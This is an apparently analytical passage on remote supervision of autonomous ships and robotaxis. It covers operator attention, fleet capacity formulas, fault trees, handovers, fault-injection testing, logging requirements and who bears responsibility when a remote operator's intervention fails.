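Øie and colleagues list boredom among the threats in their study of ships supervised from shore. They also consider an operator who is away from the desk. A fire or attack could empty the whole centre, but they think it far more likely that somebody leaves for lunch or the toilet, in which case N includes the time it takes to walk back.

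The MASS Code says companies should design watchkeeping duties "to maintain operational attentiveness", but it doesn't explain how. Regular active work, such as checking a ship's position by a second method, may help operators stay attentive. Shorter watches may also help, although they mean more changes of watch, which have drawbacks too.

### More vehicles per operator

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested how the number of missiles an operator supervises affects performance. In their simulation, 42 US Navy personnel monitored 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to new targets. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three performance measures and had poorer situational awareness. The results also suggested that performance drops once an operator is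 busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

That experiment doesn't justify giving one person 12 ships. The missiles mostly flew themselves, and the operator only had to choose targets. How many vehicles a person can manage depends on how long each can safely go without attention and how long each intervention takes. The robotics researchers Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich expressed this as:

number of vehicles = neglect time / interaction time + 1

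If a coastal ship can run for 30 minutes without attention and then needs 5 minutes of help, one operator can look after seven. If the operator also needs 3 minutes to rebuild awareness before each intervention, the interaction time becomes 8 minutes and the number falls to four. (These figures and those in the next example are illustrative.)

The formula assumes that the ships need help one after another. Suppose instead that each ship independently needs direct control 5 per cent of the time. With three ships, at least two need it at the same time 0.7 per cent of the time, or about 64 hours a year. With nine ships, the figure is 7.1 per cent, about ten times as high. Bad weather would make overlaps more common still, because it affects several ships at once.

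*Introducing ROADS* (2025) cites a question from Hashimoto and colleagues about how many extra operators the other vehicles in a group need when one requires a takeover. The study gave its operators a second screen showing the front camera view of another selected vehicle, so that they could monitor it while handling parallel requests. A second screen shortens the time it takes to switch vehicles, but one operator still cannot steer two vehicles through roadworks at once.

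### The fault trees in SAFEMASS

SAFEMASS is a two-part study for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA). In the second part, Øie and colleagues imagined three identical ships with nobody on board, supervised from shore by one bridge operator and one engine operator. They drew fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

A collision can follow if a ship's autonomous system fails in detecting an object, analysing the situation, planning a manoeuvre or carrying it out. At each step, the operator is a second layer of defence, but may not notice the failure, or may notice it and be unable to do the right thing in time. A collision can also follow if supervision is lost altogether and the ship fails to enter a fallback state.

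For any of the first four branches, the probability of failure is:

P = s × [u + (1 − u) × w]

Here s is the probability that the system fails, u is the probability that the operator doesn't notice, and w is the probability that an operator who has noticed doesn't act correctly in time. If u is 0.2 and w is 0.3, the operator fails to rescue the ship in 44 per cent of cases. If the alarm comes late and w rises to 0.8, the figure becomes 84 per cent. These values are only illustrative. Øie and colleagues chose not to put numbers on their trees because they had no valid data and didn't trust expert guesses.

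Their qualitative findings are still useful. Each step takes time, so a failure in the last one is among the most dangerous. If the software detects the ferry and plans the turn correctly but the ship doesn't turn, the operator has the most to do in the least time. They have to find every nearby vessel, work out where each is going, and plan and carry out a manoeuvre, possibly with the same faulty rudder.

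When an officer calls the captain to the bridge of an ordinary ship, the officer can explain what has happened and what worries them. An operator ashore of an autonomous ship has only the current picture and perhaps a recording of the last few minutes, which takes time to watch.

Direct control of one ship also takes up most of the operators' attention. In the study's example, one ship has a critical equipment failure while the other two are in dense traffic. Øie and colleagues recommend strict limits on how many ships the operators may control by hand at once, and suggest that a critical event on one ship should automatically send the others into a fallback state. The fallback would free the operators' attention, but stopping two ships in dense traffic could create new dangers.

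In the first part of the study, on ships that still had officers on board, Øie and colleagues found that successful intervention depends on four conditions. The system has to inform the officer in time. The officer has to get to the controls, build awareness in the time left, and know how and when to respond. The last condition depends on practice, which automation takes away.

### Bainbridge's argument

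The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. She argued that designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

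Automation makes it harder for operators both to monitor a process and to take control of it. A person who rarely controls the process by hand loses the skill, and an abnormal situation demands more skill than a normal one. Operators also come to understand a process by working with it, so someone who has only been watching takes over with a poorer understanding. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's findings to argue that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which seldom need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

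Automation lengthens N, A and D in the inequality for the people who remain. It may also leave them less time to act, if the system handles a problem alone until the situation is nearly hopeless and only then requests help. A rushed operator may misunderstand what the system is doing and cancel a correct manoeuvre. Øie and colleagues point out that such a mistake can remove two defences at once: the system's attempt to reach a safe state and the person who was supposed to help.

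A remote operations centre may give operators more practice at takeovers than Bainbridge's control rooms could, because its operators can share a fleet. If each of 50 ships needs a takeover once a year, a navigator who stays on one ship gets one takeover a year, while ten operators who share the fleet get about five each. Five real takeovers a year are still too few to keep up the skill. Øie and colleagues recommend realistic training, such as in simulators, often enough to stop skills from fading.

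Her argument applies most strongly to remote supervisors. Remote assistants answer requests throughout the day, so they stay in practice with ordinary questions but still get little practice with unusual ones.

### Handover between operators

When one operator takes over from another, the new one has to build awareness from the beginning. Under the MASS Code, the company should provide "sufficient time, resources and procedures" for this before anyone takes responsibility for a ship or a watch. Several masters may be responsible for a ship during one voyage, but only one at a time. The two control stations should be able to transfer all the necessary information between them, and the ship should remain under control throughout.

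The Code gives no minimum duration. Bainbridge observed that operators in process plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A navigator taking over one ship in open water may need less time, and an operator taking over several ships may need more.

Screens can show the new operator each ship's position and speed. The outgoing operator has to add what the data leave out, such as an agreement with the ferry's officer about which side to pass on, or a doubt about a radar that has twice lost a target. The new operator should then repeat the important points back, because a nod doesn't show that they have understood.

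Handovers limit how far shorter watches can solve the problem of attention. If both operators have to be present for 10 minutes at each change, half-hour watches require a third more staff time than keeping one operator on duty with no overlap. With four-hour watches, the extra is about 4 per cent. Operators can also fail to pass on information at each change. Alternating between watching and other work within the same watch may be a better compromise.

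The inequality also shows when a handover is too dangerous to start. If a handover takes 10 minutes and an intervention could take another 5, nobody should begin a handover when a close encounter is less than 15 minutes away. At a closing speed of 20 knots, this rules out a handover whenever a ship on a possible collision course is within 5 nautical miles. A busy strait may never have a 15-minute gap, so the company has to schedule handovers before the ship enters it.

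An operator who falls ill can't give a proper handover. Øie and colleagues recommend keeping an off-duty operator on call and training the engine operator to cover the bridge operator's critical tasks. They also suggest a button that puts the whole fleet into its fallback state. If the replacement needs half an hour to reach the centre and understand the situation, the ships have to stay safe for at least that long without expert help.

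Control also has to pass back from the remote driver to the software. In the process that experts described for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, the driver first brings the car into a safe state and then requests autonomous driving. The car has to signal when self-driving is available again, and the driver keeps monitoring the car until disconnecting. A driver who disconnects early may leave the car with nobody in control.

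### A ship and a pedestrian

Two ships 3 nautical miles apart and closing at 20 knots will meet in 9 minutes. If they approach at the same angle as the cargo ship and the ferry, the cargo ship has to begin its turn about 4 minutes before the projected collision to pass half a mile clear.

If a pedestrian steps into the road about 42 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car will reach them in 3 seconds unless it slows down. Under hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 14 metres to stop. It therefore has to start braking within the first 28 metres, which it covers in 2 seconds.

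| | Ship | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Time until harm (H) | 540 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Lead the vehicle needs (E) | 240 seconds | 1 second |
| Delay on the link (L) | 2 seconds (assumed) | 0.5 seconds, as in Luxembourg |
| Left to notice, understand and decide | 298 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

The ship's operator has almost 5 minutes to intervene. If the operator takes a minute to notice the problem and 162 seconds to understand the situation (the slower of the two averages from the field trials), 76 seconds remain for a decision, so the ship can pass safely even with a fairly slow operator.

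This depends on an early alarm. If the operator learns of the danger only when the ships are 1.5 nautical miles apart, the ships will meet in 4.5 minutes. The time needed for the turn and the delay in the link leave 28 seconds for everything else, and an operator who has just joined would probably miss the deadline. A later, sharper turn might still prevent the collision, but the ships would pass less than half a mile apart.

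In the car's case, 1.5 seconds is far too short for an operator who isn't already watching. Building awareness alone would take almost 20 times as long, even at the shorter of the two averages, 29 seconds. A remote driver who is already steering and looking at the right spot might react in 1.5 seconds, but with no margin. If that driver took half a second longer, the car would still be travelling at about 35 km/h when it hit the pedestrian.

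### Which dangers an override can address

The boundaries in the following table are approximate and assume that the operator receives a clear alert.

| Time until harm | Examples | Who can deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Less than about 10 seconds | A pedestrian steps out; the car ahead brakes | The system alone |
| 10 seconds to about 5 minutes | A rowing boat half a mile ahead of the cargo ship; a flooded road round the next bend | An operator who is already watching, or the system |
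| More than about 5 minutes | A ferry on a crossing course; worsening weather | A remote supervisor |
| No fixed limit while the vehicle waits safely | A stopped car facing a school bus; a car that has pulled over after a crash | A remote assistant |

For the first group, the company has to show that the software is safe without an operator's help. Even an operator with a working override and the power to start corrective action "at any time" wouldn't have time to act when a pedestrian steps out, so the company can't count the override as a second layer of protection against that hazard.

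In the second group, the system can often move a danger into a later row by slowing down. If the cargo ship's software can't identify an echo one nautical mile ahead with confidence and reduces speed from 12 knots to 6, the ship will reach the echo in 10 minutes rather than 5. A car can slow down near an object it can't identify, or stop and request instructions from its operator. The software has to act before it confirms the danger, because waiting for confirmation may use up the extra minutes. Slowing down for every doubtful echo would make the ship late, so the company has to decide how much delay to accept to give its operators time to act.

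## Testing, records and responsibility

A company that relies on a remote operator to prevent accidents should be able to show, before the service starts, that the operator gets enough information and can act on it in time. How much testing this takes depends on whether the operator's mistakes can hurt people. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), written for MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, recommends assuming that they can. It advises robotaxi companies to develop, test and run remote assistance as a safety-critical function until there is enough evidence that remote assistance adds no safety risk.

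Operations centres mainly exist to keep a fleet running efficiently, but while the driving software is immature, their work can also affect safety. The industry doesn't clearly separate efficiency tasks from safety tasks. If a centre's work affects safety at all, Rudin and colleagues want the company to cover the centre in its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. MITRE produced the study with industry partners. It describes current practice using data from two operations centres and the experience of people who had worked in others.

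A company that says its software ignores dangerous advice can test the claim in a simulator or on a closed track. It can give its cars wrong answers, for example that a red light is green or that a school bus is a lorry, and count how often the cars act on them. The car in Austin would have failed this test. If the cars never act on a wrong answer in enough trials, the company has good evidence that a wrong answer does little harm.

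### What counts as a safeguard

Before testing operators, a company has to work out which accidents they are supposed to prevent. Between 2020 and 2024, the classification society DNV developed a method for this under contract to EMSA, called the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT). National authorities can use it to analyse preliminary designs for autonomous ships, and IMO's MASS Code refers to it as one possible risk assessment method.

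*The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) divides risk assessment into five parts. Analysts describe each function and who or what performs it, look for ways it could become unsafe, list the measures that could still prevent an accident, rate the remaining risk and decide on further controls.

The most useful part of RBAT for remote operation is its rules on when a human intervention counts as a separate safeguard. A person or system that performs a task can't also supervise it. If the navigation software raises an alarm about its own failure, analysts treat the alarm as part of the software's self-checking, because the same fault could silence the alarm.

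One operator can take part in several safeguards, but analysts may count only as many as there are independent ways to detect the danger. Suppose the ship's main software misses the ferry, and the company lists three safeguards:

- a separate collision-avoidance system turns the ship
- the operator turns the ship after an alarm from that system
- the operator turns the ship after seeing the ferry on camera

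The company can count only two of these, because the first two both fail if the collision-avoidance system misses the ferry.

The camera safeguard also requires somebody to watch. RBAT distinguishes active supervision, in which a person watches continuously, from passive supervision, in which a person is available to respond to alarms. Choosing passive supervision can lower the safeguards' rated effectiveness by one level in many scenarios. A company that claims active supervision has to write it into job descriptions and procedures.

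A long list of fallbacks may add little safety. Kvinnesland and colleagues give an example with eight steps, from an evasive turn by the software to an emergency shutdown of the thrusters from shore. If the ship is responding normally but heading for a ferry, only the first four can help. The other four are for a ship that is hard to control, and nobody will use them unless someone has noticed the ferry.

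RBAT needs no probability estimates. EMSA lists this as a strength, and it suits new kinds of ship with little accident history. But it also means that a safeguard qualifies if the analysts feel confident in it, so they should record their assumptions for later testing. For example, a simulator trial can check the assumption that the operator will notice the ferry on camera within two minutes. The MASS Code similarly says companies should verify that the safeguards in their risk assessment are effective.

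### Trials with inserted faults

Most of these trials should be run in a simulator, because aiming a real ship at a real ferry would be dangerous. To test the assumption about the camera, the tester removes the ferry from the software's list of objects but leaves it on the radar and camera pictures. In other trials, the tester might freeze the video, jam the rudder halfway through a turn or show the ferry's speed as 14 knots instead of 16.

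*CMOROC Appendix E* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023) lists minimum competences for people who operate ships from a remote centre, which such trials could cover. They include judging whether sensor readings are reliable, maintaining situational awareness when some sensors are unavailable and taking over manually in all situations. Senior navigators should also be able to interpret errors that follow from earlier errors. The list has no time limits or error rates, so the company has to add its own.

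A second group of operators should face the same faults with full access to the scene, as in the sufficiency test. If they also miss a fault, a better display won't solve the problem, and the company shouldn't rely on an operator to catch that fault.

For a timed override, the time inequality determines when timing starts and what the deadline is. Timing stops when the ship begins to respond.

Trials with a degraded link should continue until the operator can no longer cope. The tester adds delay, drops data or freezes the picture while commands still get through. The company can use the point at which the operator's performance collapses to decide when the ship should enter its fallback state.

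The tester should also create several problems at once. A second ship might request help while the operator is turning the first, or a robotaxi centre might receive eight times its usual number of requests.

Some trials should contain no fault at all. Otherwise an operator who stops every ship at the first doubt would get a perfect score. The pass criteria in this table are illustrative:

| Test | What the tester does | Pass criterion |
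|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Removes the ferry from the object list | Operators miss it in none of 300 trials |
| No fault | Runs ordinary encounters | Operators intervene needlessly in at most 2 per cent |
| Timed override | Freezes the navigation computer during an encounter | The ship starts its turn before the deadline in every trial |
| Degraded link | Worsens the link until operators can't cope | The ship enters its fallback state before that point |
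| Simultaneous requests | Makes a second ship need help during a takeover | Both ships stay safe, if necessary in a fallback state |
| Wrong advice | Sends a car a dangerous answer | The car acts on none of 300 |

### How many trials are enough

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

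(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So it takes about 300 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to show one below 1 in 1,000.

If 50 ships each need one rescue a year, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean about one failed rescue every two years.

Good operators can also fail the test by bad luck. If their true failure rate is 0.1 per cent, there is still a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 300 trials. A company can allow for this by running a longer test, since about 475 trials with one failure, or 630 with two, support the same 1 per cent bound. It has to choose the length and the number of permitted failures in advance. If it repeats the 300-trial test until it passes, the result is much weaker evidence. Operators with a true failure rate of 1 per cent have about a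 5 per cent chance of passing a single test, but a 22 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

The trials also have to be independent. Thirty trials with each of ten operators aren't equivalent to one trial with each of 300. Suppose one in ten of the company's operators can't read the radar display properly. A random group of ten has a 35 per cent chance of including none of them, however many trials each person completes. With a group of 30, that chance falls to 4 per cent. Varied scenarios matter for the same reason, because 300 encounters with a ferry in daylight provide little evidence of how operators would handle a rowing boat at night.

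### Passing without being safe

The easiest way to get a misleading pass in a test is to warn operators that a fault is coming. In service, they might go months without a serious failure, and people are much worse at noticing rare events. The warning can be accidental, for instance if the fault always comes ten minutes after the start or an instructor walks in just before it.

Realistic trials are slow. With one fault in each four-hour watch, 300 trials take 1,200 hours, and faults are still far more frequent than at sea. The company could finish in 30 hours with ten faults an hour, but the operators would expect faults. A reasonable compromise is to use the quick trials to measure what operators can do when alert, and fewer long watches to see how much worse they perform.

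A company can test remote assistance operators by adding recorded requests with known answers to their normal queue. The operators can't tell which requests are tests, and no car acts on the test answers. This method wouldn't be safe on a live ship, where turning to avoid a simulated ferry could cause a collision.

There are other ways to produce a good score:

- The company chooses its best operators and tests them at the start of a shift.
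- The clock starts when the alert appears, so the time the system took to raise it doesn't count.
- The tester reports only the average response time.
- The company discards failed trials as "invalid" after seeing the results.
- Operators train on the scenarios that the tester later uses.

Even a fair test result can become outdated when the company updates the software or redesigns the display. The MASS Code provides for an additional survey after major changes, such as updates that may affect a software system's security or stability.

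### Operators in the validation of ships

Paragraph 9.12 of IMO's Code sets out a sequence of detailed simulation followed by component, integration and system testing. Under the same paragraph, remote operators should take an active part in validating the system "in real-case scenarios" before it receives its certificates. This makes it harder for a company to certify a display that only its designers can use. But the paragraph doesn't specify how many operators should take part, who selects them or what score they need.

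A ship can start operating before the full-scale tests are complete. The flag state may issue provisional certificates for a set period and area once the company has tested the individual systems and the flag state has accepted any simulation results. During these trials the ship should have extra protection, such as operating in a different mode from the final design. For example, a crew could stay on board while operators ashore control the ship. The crew makes the trial safer, but the operators may take more risks if they know that someone on the bridge can correct them.

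### What to record

After an accident, investigators need to know whether the operator could have prevented it. The vehicle's log shows what the sensors recorded but not what the operator saw, so investigators need a recording of the operator's screen, the age of each image on it, and the time of every alert and command. They also need to know which controls were available, who was in charge and what else the operator was dealing with. In Austin, a recording like this could help the NTSB determine whether the operator missed the stop arms because the picture was poor.

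In a hypothetical near miss with the ferry, the log might contain these entries:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The ferry first appears on the ship's radar |
| 14:04:10 | An alert appears on the operator's screen |
| 14:04:25 | The operator opens the camera view |
| 14:05:30 | The operator orders a turn |
| 14:05:32 | The rudder starts to move |

Suppose the ship had to start turning by 14:05:00 to pass at a safe distance. The system took more than four minutes to raise the alert, which left the operator only 50 seconds to understand the scene and act. The command came 30 seconds too late, which on its own would make the operator look slow.

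The company could then replay the screen to 20 other operators, mixing it in with ordinary cases so that they don't know what to expect. If only two order the turn within 50 seconds, the alert came too late for most people. If 19 do, the cause is more likely to be specific to the original operator, perhaps training or fatigue. The comparison only works if the clocks on the ship and ashore agree. A 20-second difference could mean that the original operator really had 30 seconds, or 70.

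Under paragraph 9.10 of the MASS Code, a ship's systems should log enough detail to restore a complete record of its operations, including remote operations and automated decisions where these apply. Companies should keep the data for at least 30 days and give them to the flag state and accident investigators on request. Data stored on board should be protected from damage in an accident. The paragraph doesn't mention the operator's screen, though a complete record would need to include what it showed.

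The Code also applies the existing rules on voyage data recorders, the "black boxes" of ships, which record voices on the bridge and other data. If the bridge is empty, the relevant conversations take place ashore, so the remote operations centre needs a recorder too.

Thirty days is a short time to keep records. Officials took more than two months to make public how often Waymo's cars had stalled in the San Francisco power cut. Storage is not a serious obstacle, because a 20-megabit-per-second video stream fills about 6.5 terabytes in 30 days. A company could keep everything for 30 days and automatically save the data around every override, refused command and close encounter for several years.

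Neves da Luz argues that near misses and failed interventions may reveal more than routine voyages, because they show when an operator can no longer use their authority. Rudin and colleagues propose ten measures for robotaxi centres in service, including the response time for stopped vehicles, disruptions to emergency services and collisions involving remote assistance. These are useful, but most of them could miss a wrong answer that doesn't cause a crash. A company should also have a second person check a random sample of answers against the recordings.

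Operators may worry that their employer will use these recordings against them. Rudin and colleagues recommend a "just culture", in which staff can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment. Without such a culture, operators have a reason to hide the near misses that a company most needs to learn from.

### Does a remote assistant share responsibility?

The robotaxi companies say that remote assistants don't drive, so the software remains responsible for safety. Rudin and colleagues also define remote assistance so that the assistant is never responsible for the driving itself, but they want companies to treat the work as safety-critical. Their position is consistent, because someone can cause a crash without being at the controls, as an air traffic controller can.

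Koopman objects that the companies' position can leave nobody accountable. He imagines a robotaxi in Oklahoma, where, by his account, the law treats the computer as responsible for breaking road rules. A careless operator in Central America tells the car to go, and it kills a pedestrian. The company has told the operator that he isn't responsible for safety, and he would be hard to bring before an Oklahoma court anyway. The computer can't go to prison or lose its licence. Koopman expects competition to push companies towards the cheapest remote staff the rules allow, and eventually towards using chatbots instead.

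Koopman complains that a remote operator's careless decision would count as negligence if a driver in the car had made it. A company could reply that the victim's family can still sue it for damages, which may be true but doesn't answer his complaint. A reader commenting on his article argues that an operator's bad advice might make the car break a traffic rule but wouldn't cause a crash, because the car can keep its own collision avoidance running whatever the operator tells it. Koopman points out that a robotaxi with lidar has already hit a bus. Collision avoidance also didn't stop the car in Austin from passing the school bus.

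His preferred solution is to hold the manufacturer accountable for negligent driving whenever the computer is engaged, including when it accepts bad advice. If the computer can't cope, a qualified human driver should take over completely. Where remote driving isn't feasible, that means putting a safety driver back in the car, which removes most of the saving. He also wants states to require remote operators to hold a licence for the type of vehicle, work in a specified jurisdiction and appear by name in auditable logs.

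### When the operator takes the blame

The alternative is to hold the assistant responsible. Koopman strongly advises against this because the assistant would become a "moral crumple zone", a person whose main purpose is to absorb the blame when the machine fails. The BOAUT project raised the same concern that operators get blamed for events they could not influence.

It is unfair to blame an operator when an alert comes too late or the picture is misleading. But some mistakes are the operator's fault, such as approving a manoeuvre without opening the camera view, and a rule that never held operators responsible would excuse these too. Under a fairer rule, based on the replay test, an operator should answer for a mistake only if most trained colleagues would have avoided it with the same screen and the same time. No law prescribes this rule. Even when the operator is responsible, the company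 should have to explain why one person's mistake was enough to cause harm.

### Regulating before an accident

Rules about blame mostly take effect after somebody has been hurt. Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, wants regulators to find unreasonable risks earlier. He agrees with Koopman that the remote operator's role is safety-critical, according to the abstract of his essay reproduced in *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (Solum, 2026). He proposes adversarial audits, emergency simulations and emergency geofencing, but would leave companies free to choose how they manage the risks.

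An adversarial audit would presumably let outsiders look for weaknesses that the company has missed or does not want to find, for example by sending its cars wrong advice. An emergency simulation could recreate a city-wide power cut to measure how long the queue of requests becomes. Emergency geofencing would keep cars out of a dangerous area, such as the streets around a fire.

Flexible rules make sense because the companies use different designs, and a fixed limit on vehicles per operator could be too strict for one and too lax for another. But flexible rules only work if the regulator can see the results. Auditors would need the legal power to obtain figures like those the companies withheld from Senator Markey, and simulations would need to be unannounced.

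### The capability gap

The MASS Code requires a responsible master, so an accident report can always name a responsible person. But Neves da Luz warns of a "capability gap", in which the master lacks the means to do the job. He adds that the records should show whether the master could realistically have intervened.

A master ashore still has the duty under the law of the sea to help people in danger. If the uncrewed coastal cargo ship passes a sinking boat, having a named master meets the formal requirement, but the master can help the people in the boat only if the ship has rescue equipment that works without a crew. Neves da Luz notes that the Code calls for such equipment.

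One objection is that the capability gap doesn't determine who is legally liable. Neves da Luz accepts this and separates the master's responsibility for operating the ship from legal liability, which the Code leaves to other law. Under the Code, however, software should be traceable to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it. A company might also use his argument to claim that nobody is to blame because the master had no chance to act. But the master's lack of time or information would be evidence against the company that designed the arrangement, and it would raise the question of why the flag state approved it.
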